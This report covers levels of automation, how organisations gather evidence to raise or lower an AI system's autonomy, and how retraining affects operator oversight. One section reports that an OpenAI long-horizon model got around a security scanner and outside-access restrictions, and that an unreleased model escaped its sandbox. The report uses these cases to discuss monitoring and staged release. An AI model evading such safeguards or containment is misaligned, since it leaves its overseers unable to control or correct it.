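# Setting and changing the autonomy of machine-learning systems, and the work of the people who monitor them

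## Levels of automation and what the operator does at each

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. Most automation is partial. An aircraft's autopilot holds a height and a heading while the pilots decide where to fly, and a hospital monitor sounds an alarm but leaves the treatment to a doctor. A level of automation describes how much of a task the system does rather than a person, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used such scales since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have drawn up scales for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence from their users.

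The operator is the person responsible for watching the system and stepping in, whether a pilot, driver, clinician, controller or software user. Machine learning complicates the division of work between operator and system because the system learns its behaviour from example data, while older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. Retraining can add or remove abilities, and a change in inputs can make the system less accurate. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of the work the system may do alone, check that decision against results, and change it when the results change.

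### The ladder of 1978

The best-known ranking of levels of automation comes from work on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how these vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors, were controlled remotely. An operator at the surface could steer every movement of an arm, or could give the computer a task, such as taking a nut off a bolt, and watch. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the prevailing notion that a system was either automated or not.

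The ladder has ten rungs. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000, which later authors commonly cite.

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts it or picks another, and acts |
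| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its own choice after a fixed delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Carries out its own choice, then reports it | Reads the report and corrects afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Has to ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Sees only what the system reports |
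| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 in the table both give the operator a chance to refuse an action. At level 5 the system waits for an answer, so an absent or distracted operator holds up the work, whereas at level 6 the system goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

### Four stages of a task

The ladder mostly describes how a system chooses an action and carries it out, but much automation does neither. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

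Suppose a hospital patient's blood pressure falls after an operation. Software that watches the readings and alerts a nurse to abnormal ones automates gathering information. If it also combines the readings with laboratory results and names a likely cause, such as an infection, it automates analysis. A program that also recommends a drug and a dose extends automation to the choice of action. An infusion pump, which feeds the drug into a vein at a controlled rate, automates carrying out that action.

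Each stage has its own levels of automation. The alerting software can highlight an abnormal reading and leave the others on the screen, or it can hide everything it classes as normal. The diagnostic software can list five possible causes or name one. The level at one stage is largely independent of the level at another. For example, diagnosis may be fully automatic while the doctor chooses the treatment unaided, or the reverse.

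### Degree of automation, and a case it cannot rank

To compare systems across both dimensions, researchers use the degree of automation, a ranking that combines level and stage. Higher levels and later stages both count as more automation. If *s* is the stage and *l* is the level, a system at (*s*, *l*) has a lower degree than a system at (*s*′, *l*′) when *s* ≤ *s*′ and *l* ≤ *l*′, and at least one inequality is strict. A program that names one diagnosis has a higher degree than one that lists five, because the stage is the same and the level is higher. A program that names one diagnosis and also picks the treatment has a still higher degree.

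The rule cannot rank two systems when one automates a later stage and the other has a higher level of automation. Suppose software in hospital A makes the diagnosis without human involvement, and doctors then choose every treatment themselves. In hospital B, doctors make the diagnosis, and software then lists some treatments for them to consider. Hospital A automates an early stage at a high level, while hospital B automates a later stage at a low level. Deciding which has more automation would require knowing how many steps of level equal one step of stage, and nobody has established that. The ranking is ordinal, meaning that it puts some pairs of systems in order without measuring the distance between them, and it leaves other pairs unordered.

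This limit matters less in experiments, because an experimenter studying how operators cope with more automation can choose systems that the rule ranks. A hospital or an airline has to compare the products on the market, which the rule may not rank.

### High- and low-automation modes

For many practical purposes, the ladder can be reduced to two modes, based on who selects the action. In the low-automation mode (levels 1 to 5), the system informs or recommends, and a person chooses or approves each action. In the high-automation mode (levels 6 to 10), the system chooses and carries out actions unless a person intervenes, though by level 10 the operator can no longer do so.

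The level of automation depends on who selects the action, not on how much of the physical work the machine does. An infusion pump that delivers the dose a doctor has set is in the low-automation mode, even though it runs for hours without anyone touching it, because the doctor selected the action. A pump that reads the patient's blood pressure, calculates a new dose and delivers it is in the high-automation mode, even if a nurse sits beside it.

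The operator's job depends on whether the system only proposes actions or also carries them out. When the system only proposes, the operator judges proposals one at a time, and the pace of the work depends on how fast the operator judges them. When the system acts, the operator becomes a supervisor. A Human Factors and Ergonomics Society text on the future of the field lists planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring what it does among the parts of supervision. During normal operation, monitoring can leave the operator with almost no visible work. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation over the preceding 15 years had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

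Another common set of terms describes the same difference by the person's position. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) describes people as "in the loop" when they control the system directly and make decisions in real time. They are "on the loop" when they set goals and limits, oversee the system and can still intervene. They are "out of the loop" when the system does routine work without them, though exceptional cases may bring them back.

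Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish levels from modes, which many writers treat as the same thing. A level is a division of work that the technology makes possible, while a mode is the state of the system that users actually encounter at a given moment. One car may offer several modes, and each extra mode adds transitions that the driver has to understand. Flemisch and colleagues warn that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart, and that too many can leave them dangerously confused about which one is active. Designers therefore have reason to leave out some modes that the technology would allow. An organisation can restrict the choice further by setting a standing level, which is the highest level it authorises the system to use in a given setting until it changes the authorisation.

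### Sector scales that use the words differently

Several industries have their own scales, and the level numbers are not interchangeable. The public most often encounters the scale for cars. The German Federal Highway Research Institute defined levels for driving in 2012, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, later adapted them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) summarised SAE's 2014 edition. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or speed, and at Level 2 the driver can have hands off the wheel and foot off the pedals at the same time. At Level 3 the car takes over safety-critical functions in certain traffic or surroundings. At Level 4 it performs all of those functions within certain areas and weather conditions, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere a human driver could.

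A car at SAE Level 2 of 5 steers, accelerates and brakes without needing the driver's approval for each action, while the driver only monitors. Judged by who selects the action, it is in the high-automation mode for steering and speed, and it would rank above level 5 on the 1978 ladder. Its SAE number is low because the driver is still responsible for watching the road, and the scale gives great weight to that responsibility and to the range of conditions the car can handle. Someone who takes "Level 2" to mean that the person does most of the work will misjudge the driver's task, which is to stay attentive to a machine that needs no help for long stretches.

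*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It sets out five levels, each named for the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the developer chooses the level separately from the agent's capabilities, they held the model, its tools and the user's request constant and varied only the user's role. The request was for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

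When the user is an operator, they plan and do the research, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and offers code completions. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the user edits directly. The two then divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and works for longer periods and asks the user questions, for instance about which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take control.

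Two of Feng and colleagues' role names are easy to misread. Their "operator" does most of the task by hand, whereas an operator in aviation or process control may only watch. Their "approver" ranks fourth of five, but approval of each action is only halfway up the 1978 ladder. Feng and colleagues classify a capable agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy, so their approver presumably approves only some actions. An agent that waits for consent at every step is in the low-automation mode, regardless of how the product is labeled.

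They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody checking its sums.

### What machine learning changes

These scales all describe how work is divided, but not how well the system does its part, which is harder to state for machine learning than for older automation. An engineer can write down the conditions under which a conventional autopilot holds altitude, and test it against them. By contrast, a learned system gives the right answer in some proportion of cases that resemble those it was tested on.

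A model's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that a diagnostic model is right for 98 in 100 adults and 68 in 100 children, and that nine in ten patients are adults. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. A hospital might reasonably let the model act alone for adults and only advise on children, which it could not do if it set a single level of automation for the whole system.

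A system's competence also changes over time. A retrained model may do better on average but worse on some inputs that the old one handled. Even an unchanged model can lose accuracy when the world changes. Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza outbreaks from web searches, did well at first but later failed, and Google withdrew it. Shneiderman attributes the failure to changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and society that its programmers had not anticipated. A level of automation that suited such a system at launch would have been wrong later, even if the specified division of work between the system and its operator stayed the same.

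### Whether levels are a useful concept

Some critics would abandon the term "levels of autonomy" altogether. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense do so. The Board wanted the armed forces to make more use of proven automated functions, such as automatic landing, but it argued that levels had led to bad designs. They drew attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle works at one level for a whole mission, when a system can perform several functions at once, each at a different level. For example, an unmanned aircraft may follow its route alone while a person points the camera.

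The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers explicitly assign each cognitive function to the computer or to a person, for each phase of a mission and each rank of the people involved. It also wanted designers to state the trade-offs of each choice. For example, software optimised for situations its designers understand gives more precise results in those situations but becomes more brittle in others.

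Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line, because this suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody could react in time, while playing the piano has the reverse. He is most interested in systems with high levels of both, such as surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions. His argument is persuasive for a task as a whole, where a person can set goals and limits and leave much of the execution to a machine. It is less persuasive for a single action. A drug pump either waits for a doctor to approve a particular dose or it does not, so giving the pump more freedom over that dose gives the doctor less control.

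In an exchange with another researcher, David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of levels based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. If so, an employer could not use a system's level alone to predict how its operators will perform.

Defenders of levels can concede much of this. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the original ladder was never meant to guide design, and Sheridan himself, quoted by Shneiderman, remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Flemisch and colleagues still find levels very valuable to engineers, though not clear enough for users without other concepts beside them. Levels allow systems to be compared. For example, two versions of the same system can differ in whether they wait for approval, and a ranking records that difference in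 a form that experimenters can test and regulators can write into a rule. The ranking can do this without measuring intelligence or serving as a plan for development. But because a system can operate at several levels at once, as the Board points out, each level has to be assigned to a named function in a named phase of the work, and for a learned system also to a particular version and range of inputs.

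## The evidence for raising or lowering a system's level

An organisation that sets a standing level for a function has to decide what evidence would justify that level. Usually the system first runs alongside people but has no authority. The organisation then gives it authority over a few cases, and over more if the results are good. At each step the organisation needs enough cases to support its claim about how rarely the system fails, and it should decide in advance which results would lead it to lower the system by one level.

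### Capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish between being able to do a task alone and having permission to do so. They apply this distinction to AI agents at ExxonMobil, where they work, and give each system two ratings. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what the system can technically do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation.

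The allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, describes what the organisation permits the agent to do. At A1 the agent does one bounded task when a person calls on it. At A2 it recommends actions, and people carry them out. At A3 it acts, but a person must approve the action, be able to reverse it, or have a way to limit the damage. At A4 people set the goal and the limits without approving individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

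Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits its permission level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable for it. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is capable of A3, but the company lets it only advise, at A2, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

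The company can change either permission without reassessing capability. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the data-repair system could start at A2, move to A3 as confidence grows and the means of reversing errors improve, and go back to A2 if conditions change. They do not specify how much evidence each move would need. The capability ratings cannot settle this, because they describe what kinds of things a system can do, such as planning and using tools, not how well it does them. The two examples show that a company can apply the distinction, but without failure rates they are weak evidence that doing so prevents harm.

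It is also debatable whether capability should limit a system's autonomy at all. Feng and colleagues note that a less capable agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues agree in principle, yet their table limits a pattern-recognition model to A1, however simple its task. Under that rule, an airbag controller that recognises a crash would have to wait for someone to call on it. Basing the limit on measured reliability at the particular task would avoid this problem.

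### Operating conditions and a trial without authority

Developers must specify the conditions a system will work in before anyone can measure its reliability. For an infusion pump whose software is to set drug doses by itself, these might be adult patients in one intensive care unit, two named drugs, and readings from one model of sensor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls such limits the operational domain in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It expects developers to provide a way to detect inputs outside the limits and keep the operation safe when they occur. Detecting such inputs is fairly simple for a table of sensor readings, where software can check each value against a range, but much harder for images, because no short list of ranges describes what an image may show.

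The system then works on real cases but has no authority to act on them, which engineers often call shadow running. The pump's software calculates a dose for each patient, while the doctors set the actual dose without seeing the software's. If they saw it, they might follow it, and their agreement would be poor evidence that it was right. When the two doses differ, either could be wrong, so other doctors should judge them without knowing which came from the software.

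Shadow running cannot show what the software's dose would have done to the patient, or how well nurses will watch a pump that acts by itself. An organisation may therefore still need a period in which people and the system overlap in live use. For AI systems used in aviation training, EASA recommends such an overlap when the system enters service, to confirm that it performs safely and appropriately.

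### How many clean cases are enough

Conventional aviation safety assessments treat only hardware as liable to random failure, so they calculate no failure rate for software and rely on a disciplined development process to keep its errors rare. But a machine-learning model's errors are statistical. Where a safety case needs numbers, EASA wants the developer to use a conservative estimate of how often the model will fail.

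A clean record provides one such estimate. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. When *n* is large, this value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

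The table shows how many clean cases different claims require, and how long a unit that treats 50 patients a day would take to collect them.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 50 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 60 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 20 months |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 16 years |

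A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 then needs roughly 4,700 cases. An organisation should choose the number of cases and the permitted number of failures before it starts. A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases is ten times better than a target of 1 in 1,000, but it has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. If the test allows one failure in 4,750 cases, the same system passes about 92 per cent of the time.

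The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The cases have to be independent. If 3,000 readings come from 100 patients, and the software's errors depend mostly on the patient, the evidence is closer to 100 cases than to 3,000.
- They have to resemble the cases that the system will meet in use. A trial on weekday mornings is poor evidence about nights, when the patients and the staff may differ.
- Someone has to notice the failures. If reviewers catch only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/*n*.
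- The team must not keep trying new versions until one passes. If 20 versions all fail at a rate of 1 in 1,000, on average one of them will still get through 3,000 cases cleanly.

For the same reason, a clean record belongs to the version that earned it, and a retrained model may need fresh approval.

### Averages that hide a weak group

A group for which a system performs poorly, like the children in the earlier diagnostic example, is easier to miss when it is small. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients has kidney failure, and that the pump's software gives a wrong dose to 1 in 20 of them but to only 1 in 2,000 of the other patients. Among 100,000 patients, about 50 with kidney failure and 50 without it would receive a wrong dose. The overall rate of about 1 in 1,000 may meet the hospital's target, even though patients with kidney failure face 100 times the risk that other patients do.

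A trial with no errors can also miss a high failure rate in a small group of patients. A random sample of 3,000 patients would include about 30 with kidney failure. If the software made no errors, the hospital could say that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients overall, but for those with kidney failure it could rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. To support the stricter claim for them, the hospital would need 3,000 such patients, which would take a random sample of about 300,000 people. It would do better to recruit more patients with kidney failure, or to keep the software at a lower level for them.

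Testing many groups also increases the chance of a misleading result in at least one. If a hospital calculates separate 95 per cent bounds for ten independent groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 40 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten at once, it would need about 5,300 clean cases in each group instead of 3,000. The organisation also has to choose which groups to test, and it may overlook an important one.

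### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits the harm a system can do while the organisation collects cases. The pump might first recommend doses, then deliver them after a doctor approves, and then make small dose changes without approval in one ward. Each stage should have its own operating conditions and required number of cases.

Results from a stage in which people approve each action do not transfer directly to a stage without approval. If 3,000 patients come to no harm while doctors approve each dose, the doctors may have corrected the software's mistakes. The hospital therefore has to record what the software proposed before anyone changed it. It also has to check that the doctors are reviewing the proposals, since doctors who approve by habit have already raised the pump's level of autonomy in practice.

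An organisation can also limit what the system can access or change. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank agents by their reach, from working only on text that a person supplies to making final changes in official records. At the levels in between, an agent may read outside sources or save a draft that an official can amend before submission. They argue that an agent's reach should be narrower when people are less involved, because they have fewer chances to correct it. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page might run unattended, while one that files contracts would need sign-off at consequential steps.

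Safin and Balta sketch this trade-off but do not measure it. Their sketch still gives an organisation a way to collect evidence about unattended work before mistakes have serious consequences. They also point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

### Criteria for promotion and demotion

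Raising a system's level requires a long record, but lowering it should not. A hospital might return the pump to recommending doses after any error that seriously harms a patient, or as soon as the ward begins using a sensor outside the approved conditions. For less serious errors, it can set a limit in advance and make the same change if the errors exceed it.

Suppose the approved failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the hospital demotes the pump if it makes four or more errors in a batch of 1,000 cases. If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, each batch has about a 2 per cent chance of triggering a demotion. If the rate has risen to 5 in 1,000, the chance is about 73 per cent. Over 50 batches, however, a pump whose failure rate has not risen has about a 62 per cent chance of at least one needless demotion. A hospital may accept this if demotion takes up only some of the doctors' time, while a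 missed decline could injure patients.

Lowering a system's level is not always safer. The medical-device textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an eye-surgery robot, where real-time human control may be less safe because the surgeon has limited awareness of the situation and limited ability to decide in time. It recommends continuous oversight and periodic reviews of results instead. A sensible way to lower the level of such a device might be to use it on fewer kinds of patient, or to stop using it, rather than to give a person control of each movement.

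### Who signs

Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. The person who signs the permission should therefore be responsible for the consequences and able to withdraw it. The developers can supply the evidence, but they have an interest in seeing their system promoted. The signed record should name the function, version, operating conditions and level, along with the results that would trigger demotion. Demotion should need fewer signatures than promotion, so that a nurse on a night shift can put the pump back under a doctor's control without waiting for a committee.

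Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should also certify an agent's level of autonomy. Their autonomy certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it if the agent's specifications or environment changed.

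Feng and colleagues suggest first testing an agent with no help from a user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it reaches that rate, and the involvement it needed determines its level. This would measure how much help an agent needs, but not how much damage its remaining failures would do. An agent that succeeds alone 95 per cent of the time may be good enough to sort photographs but not to set drug doses. A certificate could therefore confirm how independently an agent behaves, but the hospital or company using the agent would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

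### A pause and partial restoration at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a case in which the company withdrew permission and later restored some of it. The company had given limited internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff monitored its use and found behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The model got around a security scanner and restrictions on outside access. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

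OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

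Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The comparison is less certain because the model might not repeat the same actions in a replay. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

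This is good evidence for releasing a system in stages, because limited access and monitoring let OpenAI find the problem before more people had the model. The earlier tests did not meet the requirement that cases resemble real use, because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. The evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI did not say how many sessions there were before or after the pause, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the company itself judged how serious the missed actions were. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company separately decided to pause frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

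### European requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act does not prescribe a level of automation, but oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

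The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation.

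Aviation follows a separate regulatory route. The Act amended EU aviation law, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide work with the user. The table combines the sublevels in EASA's 2024 concept paper with Level 0 from *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026).

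| EASA level | What the system does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps to choose a decision or an action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out actions, and may select them, in cooperation with the user | Directs it, and can override any action |
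| 2B | Also takes some authority over decisions and adjusts the division of tasks in real time | Collaborates with it, and can override any action |
| 3A | Decides and acts with high authority | Intervenes only where safety requires it |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Is absent from the operation |

EASA separates Level 1 from Level 2 by who carries out the action. The high- and low-automation modes depend on who selects the action, so Level 2 covers both. If a pilot decides to configure the aircraft for landing and the system makes the changes, the system is at Level 2A but in the low-automation mode. A system that selects the action itself can also be at Level 2A, provided the pilot can override it.

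EASA grades the severity of a system's possible failures separately from its AI level, and both affect whether it will accept the system. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will initially exclude machine learning from the most safety-critical functions, even if the system only assists. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting its most demanding objectives. Counting failure-free hours could not supply the missing evidence, because European guidance for large aeroplanes expects catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with the 3/*n* bound would require around three billion hours without a catastrophic failure.

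EASA is still developing the rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA released draft guidance for Level 3 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*).

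## What changes when the system is retrained

A hospital that lets a pump set doses by itself has evidence about how one version of the software works with a particular mix of patients. If the supplier retrains the model, or the ward starts to admit different patients, that evidence no longer describes the system the hospital is using.

### Retraining, continuous learning and drift

In planned retraining, a developer trains a new version on newer or larger data and chooses when to release it. The old version can keep working while the developer tests its replacement, but the time for testing may be short. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson note in *Implementing requirements using ML* that some applications may need weekly or even nightly updates. A unit that needs 60 days to collect enough clean cases could never finish testing a weekly version on live patients before the next one arrived, and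 would have to rely mostly on stored cases.

Replacing another component can have the same effect as retraining. Many language-model systems use a retriever, a program that finds documents for the model to draw on. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines the effects of replacing the retriever, and cites earlier work in which search results improved on average but got worse for some queries. An organisation should therefore treat a new retriever as a new version of the system, even if the language model is the same.

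In continuous learning, the model adjusts itself as it works, so no version stays fixed long enough to build up a track record. A developer can get around this by letting a copy learn in the background, freezing it at intervals, and testing each frozen copy before it replaces the working model, which amounts to planned retraining. If the working model has to adapt immediately, the developer needs evidence about the learning process itself and firm limits on how far the outputs may move, such as a maximum dose.

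Drift is a change in the inputs or the environment that makes an unchanged model less accurate. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues) describes how this could happen to a model that predicts whether a breast cancer patient will survive for five years. More screening may find tumours while they are smaller, so the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Better treatment may also help a patient with the same tumour live longer than the model predicts. The paper cites one study in which performance deteriorated as early as a year after deployment.

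Software can detect a change in a model's inputs without outcome data. One method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a measurement, such as tumour size, in the old and new data. Another method is to train a second model to tell old records from new ones. If the second model does better than chance, the inputs have changed. A change in inputs does not prove that the original model has become less accurate. If the new data include more small tumours, for example, the model may still handle them well.

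Neither method would detect that better treatment had lengthened survival, since the inputs could look the same. The hospital needs data on outcomes to detect this change, and it has to wait five years to know whether a five-year prediction was right.

### How a more accurate model can make a worse team

Planned retraining usually aims to raise accuracy, but a more accurate version may still warrant less automation than the one it replaces. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed why. People who work with a system learn where it fails and check it there. If a new version fails somewhere else, they will be checking in the wrong place.

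In one experiment, people recruited online inspected products on a simulated assembly line. For each product, they could accept an AI's recommendation or do the inspection themselves. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. Each person and AI together did better when the new AI's errors fitted what the person had already learned, but worse when it made errors where the old one had been right. The task was artificial, and the pattern of errors was simple enough to learn quickly. Professionals may have a vaguer idea of where their system fails, in which case an update would invalidate less of what they know.

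Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update by looking only at the cases that the old version got right:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. Later researchers often report 1 minus this score as the negative flip rate. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

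Suppose software recommends doses for 1,000 patients. The old version is wrong for 100 of them, all among the 200 who take other drugs that interact with the treatment. The doctors have learned this, so they check every recommendation for those 200, catch 90 of the 100 errors, and accept the other 800 recommendations without checking them. The new version handles interactions much better, but it makes 40 errors among the 800, most of them for underweight patients.

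| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 patients whom doctors check | 100 | 30 |
| Errors among the 800 whom they do not check | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy of the software | 90% | 93% |
| Errors that reach patients | 10 | 43 |

The retrained software is more accurate, yet more than four times as many errors reach patients. This is because the doctors' checks suited the old version, not because the doctors have become complacent. If the hospital had let the old version act alone on the 800 cases, its record of no failures would have supported a failure rate below about 0.4 per cent by the 3/*n* rule, but the new version fails on 5 per cent of those cases.

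If none of the remaining 30 errors is new, the compatibility of this update is 860 ÷ 900, or about 96 per cent. This score gives every new error the same weight, whether or not a doctor checks the case. If the 40 new errors had all been among the patients whom doctors check, the score would be the same, but only 7 errors would get through. If there were only 8 new errors, all among the unchecked patients, compatibility would be about 99 per cent, but the team would do worse than before. Together with the 3 errors that doctors miss in the cases they check, 11 errors would reach patients instead of 10. A hospital therefore has to count new errors separately for the cases that nobody checks.

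### The trade-off with accuracy

If the old version made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a new version could reach 93 per cent accuracy by correcting 30 of them and making no new ones. Ordinary training is not designed to avoid new errors, because it penalises an error equally whether or not the old version got that case right. Bansal and colleagues tested updates on three kinds of prediction (reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk) and found that standard algorithms did not produce updates compatible with the old version.

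They proposed adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old version got right

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily, which generally reduces accuracy somewhat, but Bansal and colleagues found that they could make updates more compatible and still improve accuracy.

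A single penalty treats all users alike, although they may have seen the system succeed on different cases. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by around 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some users. However, personalised versions would complicate approval, since a hospital would have to test a separate model for each doctor.

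Other methods train the new model partly to imitate the old one, combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises. Adding categories is the update most likely to make a classifier fail on cases it used to get right, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). A diagnostic model that learns to recognise ten more diseases may begin to confuse some that it used to tell apart.

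### Evidence from newer models

Updated language models make new errors even when their average accuracy rises. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, released between December 2023 and April 2025. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each old model had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems Sheng and Lu counted, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8 per cent in every pair.

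These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and Sheng and Lu did not let them use an extended reasoning phase, so the exact rates may not carry over. The study also had no operators, so it supports only the first half of Bansal and colleagues' argument, that better models make new errors. It does not measure what happens to a person who relies on such a model.

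*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on that second half. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 participants worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with advice from an AI. After each decision, participants saw whether the AI had been right, then reported how likely it was to be right in future. The reported figure did not change in 67.3 per cent of 7,200 trials. The experiment did not involve an update to the AI, and someone can change their mind slightly without changing the number they report. The result is still a reason not to count on operators to notice a changed model just by working with it.

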